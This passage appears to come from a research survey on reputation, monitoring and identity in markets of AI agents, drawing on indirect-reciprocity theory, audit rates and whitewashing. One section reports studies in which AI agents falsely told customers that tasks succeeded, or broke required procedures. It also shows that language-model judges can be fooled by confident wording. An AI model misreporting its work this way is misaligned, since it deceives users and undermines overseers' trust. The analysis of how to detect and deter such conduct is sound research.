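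The partner's action is harder to collect than the agent's own. Clark and colleagues point out that agents have no reason to lie about a partner's conduct when the report does not affect their own records. In a second-order system the report does affect them, because an agent that cheats can get its victim listed as dishonest, and its own offence then counts as justified punishment.

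## When observers disagree about who is trustworthy

A label of good or bad standing can keep agents honest in a market of any size if everyone sees the same label. Without a shared registry, each agent can only keep its own list of who is good, based on the dealings it sees. Evolutionary theorists study such lists in work on indirect reciprocity, where third parties treat an agent well if it has treated others well.

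Their standard model is the donation game. An agent either gives up a payoff c so that its partner gains a larger payoff b, or does nothing. Giving counts here as being honest. When two partners each choose between these actions, g and ℓ both equal c/(b − c), as in the trade of unrelated services. The running example therefore corresponds to b = 3c.

### Image scoring and the leading eight

In this literature, a norm is a rule for judging what another agent did. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) proposed the simplest one, image scoring. An agent earns a good reputation by being honest and a bad one by being dishonest, whoever its partner was, and others are honest with it only if its reputation is good.

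Image scoring produces a first-order record, which counts even justified punishment against the agent who carries it out. Such records cannot support honesty with strict incentives when g = ℓ, as in the donation game. Each error can also set off a chain of punishments.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004, 2006) searched for norms without this weakness. They let the verdict depend on the agent's act, its partner's reputation and its own previous reputation, which allows 256 norms. Combined with 16 ways of acting on reputations, this gives 4,096 systems. Only eight kept honesty high despite errors and resisted agents that acted differently. Under all of these "leading eight", an agent becomes good if it is honest with a good partner and bad if it is dishonest with one. As in the standing norm, a good agent stays good when it is dishonest with a bad partner. The other three verdicts on dealings with bad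 partners can each be good or bad, depending on which of the eight is used.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, cover more kinds of error than earlier work. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested 1,048,576 systems in several types of game. The most stable honest systems were consistent, meaning that observers judge an agent good exactly when it acts as they would in its place. When errors are very rare, all of the leading eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma, but only one, L2, is stable in every game they studied.

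These results assume that everyone agrees on each agent's reputation, which Glynatsi and colleagues call a strong idealisation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) describes Ohtsuki and Iwasa's framework as one in which a central authority watches everyone and assigns reputations.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, see every dealing, follow the same leading-eight norm and consider one another good. A then misreads an honest act by B and lists B as bad. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, trace the beginning of what follows:

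1. A meets B and is dishonest, as the norm prescribes for a bad partner.
2. C considers B good, so A's act looks like cheating, and C lists A as bad. So does B.
3. C meets A and punishes it. A still considers itself good, because it followed the norm, so it lists C as bad.

A now distrusts both of the others, and they both distrust A, after a single mistake.

B and C remain honest with each other, and A's response depends on the norm. Under four of the leading eight norms, A treats their honesty as making amends and eventually trusts them again. Under the other four, A considers both agents bad, and helping a bad agent doesn't restore a good name, so the split lasts until somebody makes another mistake.

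Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, calculated how a larger population recovers from one disagreement if no further errors occur. Even under the two worst norms, a population of N agents recovers with probability 1 − 1/N, or 98% for 50 agents. But those 50 agents take about 175 donations on average to recover. At the error rate in the simulations, they would misread nearly 400 more acts in that time, so new disagreements arise much faster than old ones disappear.

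### The leading eight with private lists

In those simulations, each donation had a donor and a recipient chosen at random from the 50 agents. Each of the other agents had a 90% chance of seeing it, and everyone who saw it had a 5% chance of misreading it. The benefit b was five times the cost c. Each norm competed with two simple strategies, always being honest and always cheating. Agents mostly copied others who earned more and occasionally tried a strategy at random.

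The table gives the three verdicts on which the norms differ, and how common the norm and permanent cheating were in the long run.

| Norm | Good agent, honest with a bad partner | Bad agent, honest with a bad partner | Bad agent, dishonest with a bad partner | Follow the norm | Always cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | good | good | bad | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | bad | good | bad | 89.1% | 10.6% |
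| L3, Simple Standing | good | good | good | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6, Stern Judging | bad | bad | good | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7, Staying | good | bad | bad | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| L8, Judging | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% | 50.0% |

L3 to L6 fail because a cheat can earn a good reputation by cheating another cheat. In a population with equal numbers of norm followers, always-honest agents and cheats, followers of these four norms considered 31% to 50% of the cheats good. L8 appears to do better because its followers end up considering everyone bad, but they never help anybody. Under L1 and L7, the population cycles as always-honest agents displace the norm's followers, cheats displace the always-honest agents, and the norm's followers then return.

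L2 was the only norm that remained competitive, and even with L2, agents were honest in at most about 65% of cases. If everyone follows L2 and observes every interaction, honesty still falls below 70% once the error rate exceeds 5%.

### Norms that contain disagreement

Other researchers asked whether any norm can remain stable under private judgment once everyone follows it. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, found many stable rules when there were no errors, but none when there were. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found an exception in their own model, which covers the 16 norms that depend only on an agent's act and its partner's reputation, and assumes that everyone sees every dealing but judges it independently. Simple Standing can be stable there, with nearly full honesty when errors are rare. Stern Judging is never stable, because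 half of the population ends up considering any given agent good, whether it is honest or a cheat.

The difference comes from the first verdict in the table. Suppose two observers disagree about B, and a good agent is honest with B. Under Simple Standing, both observers judge that agent good, so their disagreement doesn't spread beyond B. Under Stern Judging, the observer that distrusts B now distrusts the honest agent too.

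Because of this leniency, Simple Standing is stable when errors are rare only if b is less than 2c, which means that g, the temptation to cheat, must be greater than 1. The temptation must be this strong because agents that are always honest threaten the norm. An agent that follows the norm sometimes punishes a partner that others consider good, and loses its own good reputation. An always-honest agent avoids this, and earns more if the temptation to cheat is weak. Once such agents are common, cheats can exploit them.

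If each judgment is wrong one time in ten, Simple Standing requires g to be above about 0.85. In the running example, g is only 0.5, so agents following Simple Standing would earn 0.82 per dealing, less than the 0.85 an always-honest agent would earn.

In a second paper that year, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found the same trade-off across the leading eight. L1, L3, L4 and L7 allow nearly full honesty but are stable only in this narrow range. L2 and L5 condemn a good agent for being honest with a bad partner. They withstand always-honest agents over a wider range, but only about 80% of acts under them are honest, even when observers seldom err. Under L6 and L8, at most half of acts are honest.

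These findings do not directly contradict the simulations, in which Simple Standing almost disappeared. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether an established norm can keep out rare newcomers, whereas Hilbe and colleagues asked how often a population that keeps experimenting will follow the norm. That frequency also depends on whether honesty can return after cheats have taken over.

### Scores instead of verdicts

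When observers rate others only as good or bad, one misreading can change how an observer treats someone. A graded score could absorb such errors, and Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues reported in 2023 that this kind of quantitative assessment can stabilise cooperation when information is imperfect. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a 2026 study of language-model agents, Zhu, Lin and colleagues found that binary signals could not fully replace public messages in five graded tones.

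Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, put reputation and conduct on a continuous scale. If reputations respond only weakly to conduct, or conduct only weakly to reputations, sustaining honesty requires a higher ratio of benefit to cost. When observers miss some dealings, the main effect is that they take longer to agree again. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki object that studies of this kind consider only small departures from the norm and so do not test whether outright cheats could invade.

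Graded scores also cannot make up for a complete lack of shared evidence. Murase and Hilbe (2024) prove in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* that no honest norm is evolutionarily stable when observers' opinions are statistically independent, even when reputations are graded.

### How much agreement honesty needs

In their argument, an agent, Alice, must decide whether to punish Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie will see the punishment as justified if he thinks Bob is bad, and as cheating if he doesn't. When opinions are independent, Alice can't infer Charlie's view of Bob from her own, so she gains nothing by treating bad partners differently from good ones. She does best by always being honest or always cheating, depending on how much a good reputation is worth.

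The one exception is a norm called Generous Scoring, which gives an agent the same payoff whatever it does. It relies on the same indifference as Takahashi's rule for first-order records, so other strategies earn just as much and can drift into the population.

The running example is close to this worst case. Each agent sees only its own dealings, so two agents' opinions of a third rest on different evidence. Most agents will have no opinion of any given agent, because each meets only about 1,000 of the million others.

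Murase and Hilbe show that two numbers determine whether agents want to follow a norm: the share of opinions that are good, and the chance that one observer considers an agent good if another does. The next table applies their formulas, and Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's method for the middle row, to b = 3c and judgments that are wrong one time in ten.

| Who judges | Honest acts under Simple Standing | Honest acts under Stern Judging |
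|---|---|---|
| One observer per dealing, opinions kept private | 75%, unstable | 50%, unstable |
| Everyone sees every dealing and judges it alone | 82%, unstable | 50%, unstable |
| One observer judges for everyone | 90%, stable | 90%, stable |

The shared judgment in the last row is no more accurate than the private ones, but it works better because a punisher knows that others judge its target the same way. A shared record made simple punishment workable between two partners for the same reason.

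Agents could instead align their opinions through gossip. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues that Murase and Hilbe analyse, agents repeatedly copy one another's opinions between rounds of dealing. By their formula, Stern Judging becomes stable in the running example once gossip has removed about a quarter of the disagreement, though only 61% of acts are honest then. In a group of 50, each agent would have to replace its opinion of every other agent about seven times per round. In a market of a million, it would have to do so about 140,000 times. Consensus forms slowly because agents overwrite good and bad opinions at random. News on a blacklist spreads in 24 periods only because nobody removes a name. Agents would agree at once if they all consulted the same source.

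A mixed population might also do better than one where everyone follows the same norm. In the simulations in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017), agents who judge their partners could coexist with agents who are always honest. Murase and Hilbe say it is unknown whether such mixtures would withstand a wider range of strategies.

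### Jobs that involve several agents

Disagreement becomes more damaging when an agent has to judge a whole group. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs in which each agent can contribute 1 to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor R and divided equally, so each agent would rather let the others contribute.

For groups of three, Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of a norm and a way of acting. The 128 most successful share a rule called "all good, help; one bad, halt". An agent contributes if both partners are good, and a good agent does not contribute if exactly one partner is bad. With error rates of 2%, these combinations achieve more than 90% of the payoff from full honesty, and they remain stable when R is only 1.1.

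Twelve of the 128 have a tipping point. If too many agents start out bad, the rest become bad too, because a bad agent can regain a good reputation only in the company of good ones, if at all. The tipping point disappears unless observers are much more likely to condemn an agent wrongly than to clear it wrongly. In one example, wrongful condemnations could be up to 20 times as likely as wrongful clearances without creating a tipping point.

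The theory assumes that everyone sees the same reputations. If each agent kept a private list instead, the rule would often make agents refuse to work in honest groups. Suppose each agent independently has a 10% chance of wrongly listing any other as bad. It would then wrongly list at least one partner in 19% of honest groups of three and 61% of honest groups of ten. Partners with different lists would mistake its refusal for cheating.

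### Stable against which alternatives?

Equilibrium analysis considers every possible strategy, including those that depend on the whole history of play. Evolutionary studies usually test a norm against a fixed list of mutants, which are alternative strategies that a few agents use while everyone else follows the norm.

| Study | Alternatives tested |
|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues | Always honest, always cheat |
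| Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 16 norms | The 15 other ways of judging |
| Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, leading eight | Always honest, always cheat |
| Peña and colleagues | The 15 other ways of acting, with the norm held fixed |
| Wei and colleagues, groups of three | The 63 other ways of acting, with the norm held fixed |

L2 did well against the two simplest alternatives, but further simulations by Hilbe and colleagues suggest that variants differing from it in a single entry can invade. Most of these tests also leave out strategies an operator could use, such as changing how its agent judges others or having it cheat shortly before leaving the market. The studies average payoffs over an endless series of dealings, so they don't show whether an agent that expects only 1,000 dealings would follow the norm.

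The simulations are a stricter test than equilibrium analysis in another respect, because they show whether honesty can spread again after a collapse. The objection about short lists of alternatives also applies less to Murase and Hilbe's negative result. If always being honest or always cheating already does at least as well as following the norm, testing more alternatives cannot make the norm stable.

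## How much noise reputation can bear and how much checking it needs

When all agents consult the same record, they no longer disagree about who is trustworthy, but the record can still be wrong. Most of the results so far assume that errors are rare, but in the running example the record lists one honest dealing in ten as a failure. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, calculated how much honesty a large market can sustain when errors are that common.

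Their market is infinite, and each agent sees its partner's history of successes and failures before it moves. A deal between two honest agents succeeds with probability p. If either agent cheats, the deal always fails. When an agent expects its partner to cheat, honesty can't improve its payoff or its record, so it cheats too. As under the standing rule, partners are honest with each other only if both are in good standing.

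### A ceiling on honesty

Let μ be the share of agents in good standing. An agent that cheats an honest partner gains g, but the dealing is then certain to fail, when it would otherwise have succeeded with probability p. To deter cheating, a failure must lower the agent's future payoff by at least g/p, or 0.56 in the running example. A dealing succeeds only if the partner is also in good standing and no error occurs, so dealings by an agent in good standing fail with probability 1 − pμ. Failures therefore lower its future payoff by at least (1 − pμ) × g/p per dealing on average.

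As with the limit K on offences, an agent earns μ per dealing while in good standing but averages only μ² over its lifetime. Failures can cost no more than the difference, so

μ − μ² ≥ (1 − pμ) × g/p.

The largest μ that satisfies this is

μ = (1 + g)/2 + √(((1 + g)/2)² − g/p),

and the average payoff in the market is at most μ².

For g = 0.5 and p = 0.9, at most 83% of agents can be in good standing, and the average payoff is at most 0.69. An agent in good standing then sees a quarter of its dealings fail. Errors cause about a third of those failures, and partners in bad standing cause the rest.

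If p is below 4g/(1 + g)², the square root has no real value and nobody is honest. For g = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.89, so the running example is only just above it. The average payoff can still be 0.56 just above the threshold, but it drops to 0 just below it. The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so making agents more patient does not raise the ceiling.

Honesty needs much less accuracy when the temptation to cheat is smaller. With g = 0.1, honesty is possible if p is at least 0.33. The minimum rises to 0.64 with g = 0.25 and 0.98 with g = 0.75, and above g = 1 no degree of accuracy is enough. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that large communities are best suited to low-stakes dealings, assuming that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of honesty as stakes rise.

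### Forgiving most failures

A strategy called tolerant contagion reaches the ceiling. Newcomers start in good standing and keep it after every success. After a failure, a random draw that later partners can see determines whether the agent loses its standing for good. In the running example, only about one in 1,250 failures leads to that loss, whereas every failure would under ordinary contagion. Fudenberg and Wolitzky suggest thinking of the draw as whether a failure turns into a dispute that people remember. They expect a simple limit on the number of failures to work about as well when agents stay in the market for a long time.

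The strategy needs little patience. For g = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it works for any δ above 0.44.

With the same errors, two fixed partners do better than agents in the market. Their average payoff can reach 1 − g(1 − p)/p, or 0.94, because they stop being honest only after a failure of their own. In the market, an agent can lose its standing just because it met a partner in bad standing. To make up for this, a deal in the market would have to be worth 36% more than one with a regular partner.

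The ceiling depends on Clark and colleagues' assumption that partners never settle for one self-enforcing outcome when another would be better for both, which economists call coordination-proofness. Suppose agents in good standing were honest with agents in bad standing. Any agent would then be willing to be honest with an honest partner, so two agents in bad standing could agree to be honest as well. Bad standing would then carry no penalty, so the threat of it would not deter dishonesty.

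Without this assumption, the ceiling for strategies that do not randomise their moves rises to 0.94, the same as for fixed partners. Fudenberg and Wolitzky describe a scheme that reaches it if the temptation g is small enough, which at p = 0.9 means below about 0.11. Under this scheme, agents are dishonest only if both are in bad standing, and a success can restore an agent's standing. It requires two agents in bad standing to cheat each other even when both would prefer to be honest. AI agents that can exchange a message before they deal could easily agree to ignore that rule.

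### What refusal is worth

Letting agents decline a dealing is a better remedy. In Fudenberg and Wolitzky's version, a refusal gives both sides 0 and does not count as a failure. Agents in bad standing then no longer harm the standing of others, so an agent can lose its standing only through errors in its own honest dealings. The share in good standing can reach 0.94, and the average payoff 0.94², or 0.89.

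The next table gives the highest average payoff for g = 0.5.

| p | Market | Market with refusal | Same partner every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

If agents can refuse to deal, honesty can survive at any p above g/(1 + g), which is one third here. In a market with unreliable records, adding this option matters more than making the records much more accurate.

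### How often automated judges are wrong

In a market for AI agents, an automated judge will often decide whether a service was as promised. Such a judge makes two kinds of error. It fails some honest work, which lowers p, and it passes some dishonest work. Let q be the chance that a dealing with a cheat goes down as a success. Fudenberg and Wolitzky's ceiling then allows honesty only if

p − q ≥ (1 − q) × 4g/(1 + g)².

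For g = 0.5, raising q from 0 to 0.5 raises the required p only from 0.89 to 0.94. Missed lies do less damage than false alarms, because a harsher penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, whereas false alarms remove honest agents from the market.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, measured both error rates for judges of agents that operate computers and phones. Each benchmark's own checker supplied the correct answer. A simple judge reads the record of a run once and gives a verdict. VeriCUA also inspects the files and databases the agent left behind. The figures below count VeriCUA's undecided cases as failures.

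Judging whether an agent is honest is different from judging how well it did a task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied something closer to lying, where an agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through but the database has no record of it. In 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families, agents failed 1,730 times and claimed success in 616 of those cases. Advani then asked language-model judges to tell false claims from true ones. The best judge ranked a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges took confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, a simple classifier trained on word frequencies caught 72% of the false claims, while the best judge caught 13%.

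The last two columns of the next table apply the formulas above to these error rates, on the generous assumption that honest work always succeeds. The values of p for Advani's two methods are estimated from the reported precision.

| Judge and task | Honest work passed (p) | Dishonest or failed work passed (q) | Largest g that allows honesty | Highest payoff with refusal, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
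| Simple judge, phone tasks | 70% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| VeriCUA, phone tasks | 88% | 8% | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Simple judge, desktop tasks | 75% | 28% | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| VeriCUA, desktop tasks | 71% | 14% | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Best language-model judge, false claims | about 92% | 87% | about 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Trained classifier, false claims | about 95% | 28% | 0.57 | 0.92 |

Without refusal, only the classifier would make honesty possible in the running example. If it flagged 5% of runs, it would miss about half of the false claims, but it would also accuse fewer honest agents, which would raise the largest tolerable g to 0.71.

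These figures probably overstate how well the judges would work in practice. Honest agents sometimes fail, which lowers p further. If a dealing counts as a success only when both of two services pass, VeriCUA's 88% on phone tasks becomes 77%. Cheats can also adapt. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of the classifier's and the judges' verdicts flipped.

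However, Sun and colleagues ran their judges on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger models may do better. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a judge that passes only 1% to 8% of failed web tasks, while two older judges pass at least 22% and 45%. The new judge agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. That level of agreement may still be a limit, since Rosset and colleagues cite an earlier collection of web tasks in which expert reviewers agreed on only 89.3% of labels.

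Some errors come from what the judge can see. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists reasons judges mark successful work as failed, such as relying too much on the last screenshot or missing a change that leaves no trace on the screen. A record of outcomes can also hide misconduct during the task. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5 completed 79% of retail tasks, but only 58% without breaking the required procedure.

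A judge's findings also have to reach the record. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reviewed a food-ordering agent already in use. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automated quality gate flagged none. In a larger set of 220, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had not connected its notes to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Reputations based on that gate would not distinguish honest agents from dishonest ones.

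Using a single value of p is a simplification. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An honest agent that takes on long jobs would therefore be wrongly marked as failing more often than one that sticks to short jobs. Correcting every agent's score by the judge's average error rates does not solve this. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, that correction left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Adding human checks of randomly chosen runs reduced the largest error to below 0.3 points.

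### How many dealings to check

Careful checks cost money, so a market has reason to make as few as possible. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) work out how the amount of monitoring must grow with the number of agents.

Suppose everyone in a group sees a single bit after each period, showing whether anybody cheated. If agents never make mistakes, this bit can keep a group of any size honest, because any one cheat changes it. But if each agent makes a mistake one time in ten, somebody in a group of a million always appears to have cheated, so the bit is always the same and deters nobody.

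They measure monitoring by its information capacity, B, which is the most that the signals can reduce uncertainty about the agents' individual results, in bits per period. When accidents are independent, information about one agent cannot also count as information about another, so the amounts for all N agents add up to at most B. The signals therefore carry at most B/N bits about the average agent, which limits how much that agent's conduct can influence them.

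Patience can make up for weak signals, but only to a degree that Sugaya and Wolitzky had already bounded in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023). Together, the two results show that the average temptation agents can resist is at most a constant times

√(δ/(1 − δ) × B/N).

Honesty therefore fails if (1 − δ)N/B grows without bound. In the running example, (1 − δ)N is 1,000, so B should not be far below 1,000 bits per period.

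Random audits supply this information efficiently. If an auditor checks each agent's result with probability r in every period and publishes what it finds, B is roughly rN bits. The condition then requires that r not be far below 1 − δ, or 0.1% of dealings. At that rate, an agent with an expected 1,000 dealings is audited once in its lifetime, on average.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a folk theorem for audits of this kind. The audits are sufficient if (1 − δ)N log N/B is close to zero, so r must be well above (1 − δ) log N. For a million agents, that threshold is 1.4%, or 14 audits per lifetime. In the proof, as in Matsushima's scheme, each agent is judged over long blocks of dealings, here by its own audit results. If one agent has an extraordinary run of luck, the scheme can no longer adjust that agent's reward, and everyone's behavior has to change for the rest of the block. The condition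 includes log N because such runs must be so rare that none of the million agents is likely to have one. It is not known whether a better scheme could work with fewer audits.

Both percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates. With the constants from the proof, the inequality rules out full honesty in the running example only if all the monitoring in the market conveys less than one bit per period. The earlier figure of one lie in 2,000 is a better guide to the minimum. If audits never err and a single proven lie ends an agent's career, r could be as low as 0.05%. The audits beyond that minimum are needed to distinguish cheats from unlucky agents.

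The negative result also holds when monitoring is private, and even when only a mediator sees the signals and tells agents what to do. The folk theorem requires signals that everyone sees, with a separate and independent signal for each agent. A market of strangers with private logs easily produces enough information in total, because each dealing yields about one bit on each participant. But that information is scattered among the agents, so gossip or a registry has to pool it. Audits whose results stay with the auditor would not meet the theorem's requirements.

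The required patience also depends on how a market presents its data. If the market publishes only an overall success rate, B stays about the same however many agents join, so the required patience grows in proportion to N. Separate ratings for each agent, like those on eBay, let B grow with the market. But only agents who could gain from cheating need monitoring. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in a market with one seller and many buyers, a record of the seller alone is enough.

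### Why punishing everyone fails

A market could also try to reduce monitoring by holding all agents responsible for the overall result. Suppose that everyone pays a penalty whenever fewer than 900,000 of the million agents have a good result. If all are honest and one result in ten goes wrong by accident, the number of good results varies around 900,000 with a standard deviation of 300. One agent's result then decides whether the market meets the target only about once in 750 periods, while the market misses the target in about half of all periods even though nobody has cheated. The penalty would have to be about 375 for each agent to outweigh a gain of 0.5 from cheating. Honest agents would therefore lose nearly 190 per period on average to protect a payoff of 1.

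Lowering the target makes undeserved penalties rarer, but it also makes any one agent less likely to decide whether the group passes, and the ratio between the two probabilities improves only slowly. Once undeserved penalties are rare enough to tolerate, one agent's conduct affects the result so rarely that the penalty has to be enormous. In the running example, the expected number of dealings in an agent's lifetime would need to have thousands of digits. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that collective punishment in general requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow almost exponentially with N. More precise monitoring does not help, because the punishment depends only on whether the group as a whole passes or fails.

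Much smaller groups have the same problem. If 1,000 operators shared one rating, perhaps because partners judged them by the model they all use, the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 to deter cheating without taking more from honest operators than they earn. An agent with δ = 0.999 has only about 1,000 to lose. Punishment has to fall on the operator that cheated, as it does in the large groups Sugaya and Wolitzky mention. One is Quebec's federation of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers, which monitors each member's sales.

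### Privacy-protected logs

Operators may not want competitors to see whom their agents deal with and how. One way to protect them is to publish only statistics with added noise, so that nobody can infer much about any single agent. The standard measure is differential privacy. A log is (ε, γ)-differentially private if a change in one agent's move multiplies the probability of anything the log might show by at most e^ε, apart from a difference of up to γ. (In this subsection ε measures privacy, not the share of bad types.)

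Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, show that this protection also weakens reputation. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and all signals satisfy the definition, then in any equilibrium an agent can give up at most

δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

in a single period by not acting in its short-term interest. The reason is that future partners can hardly tell whether it cheated, so its future payoff hardly depends on it.

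In the running example, payoffs range from −0.5 to 1.5, so the temptation of 0.5 becomes 0.25 on this scale. Full honesty is then impossible if ε + γ is below about 0.00025. That is very strict privacy, so the limit would not affect a log with ε = 0.1 for each dealing. Random audits also count as a privacy-protected signal, because checking k out of n agents satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and γ = k/n. When audits are the only source of information, the theorem therefore gives an exact minimum audit rate of 0.025%.

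The limit is much tighter if the guarantee covers an agent's entire history. Suppose partners would always be honest with an agent that has never cheated, and they rely on a log with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0 for the whole history. They must then be honest at least 90% of the time with an agent that always cheats. The cheater earns at least 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 per dealing, more than the 1 it would earn by being honest, so the log can't deter it, however patient it is. For g = 0.5, ε would have to be at least 0.41 for the log to deter permanent cheating.

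Pai and colleagues point out that further processing cannot undo differential privacy, so no method of scoring a differentially private log can restore the lost incentives. Their theorem does not cover what a victim learns from its own dealings, but in a market of a million agents, that knowledge deters almost no one unless the victim can share it.

Restricting who can read a record does not have the same effect. A registry could keep its data secret and tell an agent only whether its next partner is in good standing. That answer depends heavily on the partner's conduct, so it is not differentially private, but it reveals nothing else about the partner's business.

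## Identity when names are cheap and agents can be copied

A registry that lists each agent's standing deters cheating only if an agent in bad standing has to keep its name. If new names are free, the agent can drop the old one and return as a newcomer, which is called whitewashing. As Wolitzky points out, an established agent can then always expect to do at least as well as a new entrant, whatever it has done.

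Let W be the total payoff that an agent with a clean record expects from its next dealing onward, and W₀ the total that a newcomer expects. A lie gains g now and costs at most δ(W − W₀), so honesty requires

g ≤ δ(W − W₀).

Newcomers start in good standing under most of the rules discussed so far. W and W₀ are then equal, and an agent loses nothing by lying, however patient it is. An operator in the running example could lie in every dealing under a fresh name and earn 1.5 each time. Deterring this requires newcomers to earn at least 0.5 less in total than established agents.

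### Newcomers who pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much honesty remains when names are free. In their model, agents play the prisoner's dilemma with random partners, with g = ℓ = 1. After each period a share α of the agents leaves and newcomers replace them, so an agent plays 1/α games on average. Everyone sees the full history of every name.

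Agents could still deter liars who can change names by threatening to cheat everyone after the first lie, but one mistake would then end honesty for good, as it would under plain contagion. Punishing newcomers only after periods in which somebody cheated hardly helps, because in a large market somebody cheats in nearly every period, if only by mistake.

The alternative is to make every newcomer pay dues. Two established agents are honest with each other, and so are two newcomers. When an established agent meets a newcomer, the newcomer is honest, and the established agent cheats it some of the time, depending on a random signal that everyone sees. Everyone cheats an agent that breaks these rules, so a rule-breaker does best to take a new name and pay dues again. If mistakes are rare and the dues are just high enough to deter lies, the average payoff is about

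1 − α/(2 − α).

This is 0.86 for agents that expect four dealings, 0.95 for ten and 0.9995 for 1,000. With permanent names it would be close to 1.

Established agents must expect to gain enough more than newcomers that lying and returning under a new name is unprofitable. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large market, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which established agents create this gap by cheating newcomers. This wastes the least because established agents gain part of what newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on low-stakes deals is less efficient because nobody gains what newcomers lose from the smaller deals.

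In the running example, an established agent would cheat a newcomer in one dealing out of three. The newcomer loses 1.5 each time it is cheated, or 0.5 per dealing on average, which equals what a liar gains before it has to start again. The established agent collects about 0.17 of this, and the rest is wasted, though the waste is negligible when spread over 1,000 dealings.

Dues take a much larger share of an honest agent's earnings when the record sometimes shows honest acts as lies. Suppose this happens one time in ten and every real lie is recorded. The dues must then rise to 0.56, and an honest agent would pay them about 100 times in its life. This would take 5.6% of its earnings, though it would also collect dues from others. The record must also show what each side did. If it shows only that a dealing failed, a newcomer can cheat in return without being detected.

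In practice, dues often take the form of worse terms for newcomers. Friedman and Resnick mention that new eBay sellers may have to accept lower prices, and a seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. A new AI agent could offer its first job at a discount of 0.5. This would deter lies as effectively as the dues do, and it would waste nothing because the partner gains everything the newcomer gives up.

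### Fees, deposits and verified names

A market can also charge for each new name or tie names to something an operator cannot easily replace. The remedies differ in who bears the burden.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Dues | Every newcomer, with part of its loss going to established agents |
| Entry fee | Every newcomer, most heavily those with few or small dealings |
| Deposit | Cheats, honest agents that the judge wrongly condemns, and operators short of cash |
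| Verified identity | Every operator, through lost privacy, and those that cannot prove who they are |

One advantage of an entry fee over a deposit is that agents lose the fee automatically when they abandon their names, so no authority has to decide whether to confiscate it.

But a single fee rarely suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick imagine a market with α = 0.1 in which money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. By the earlier reasoning, the fee would have to be about 111 to deter the rich, but a poor player can expect at most 10 from its whole stay. Sharing the fees among current participants would return the money, but it would also encourage agents to stay just to collect a share. Fees also take a large part of what disposable agents earn. In the running example, an operator that created a new agent, with its own name, for every job would pay 0.5 each time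 to earn 1.

### One name per operator

Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single name that nobody can trace to them. They call it a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. With operators in place of people, it would work as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public. The public key will be its name.
2. It disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, signs the request with its real identity and sends it to an issuer.
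3. The issuer checks that the operator has never had a name in this market, then signs the disguised key without being able to read it.
4. The operator removes the disguise. The issuer's signature is still valid, so the operator can prove that it has no other name of this kind.

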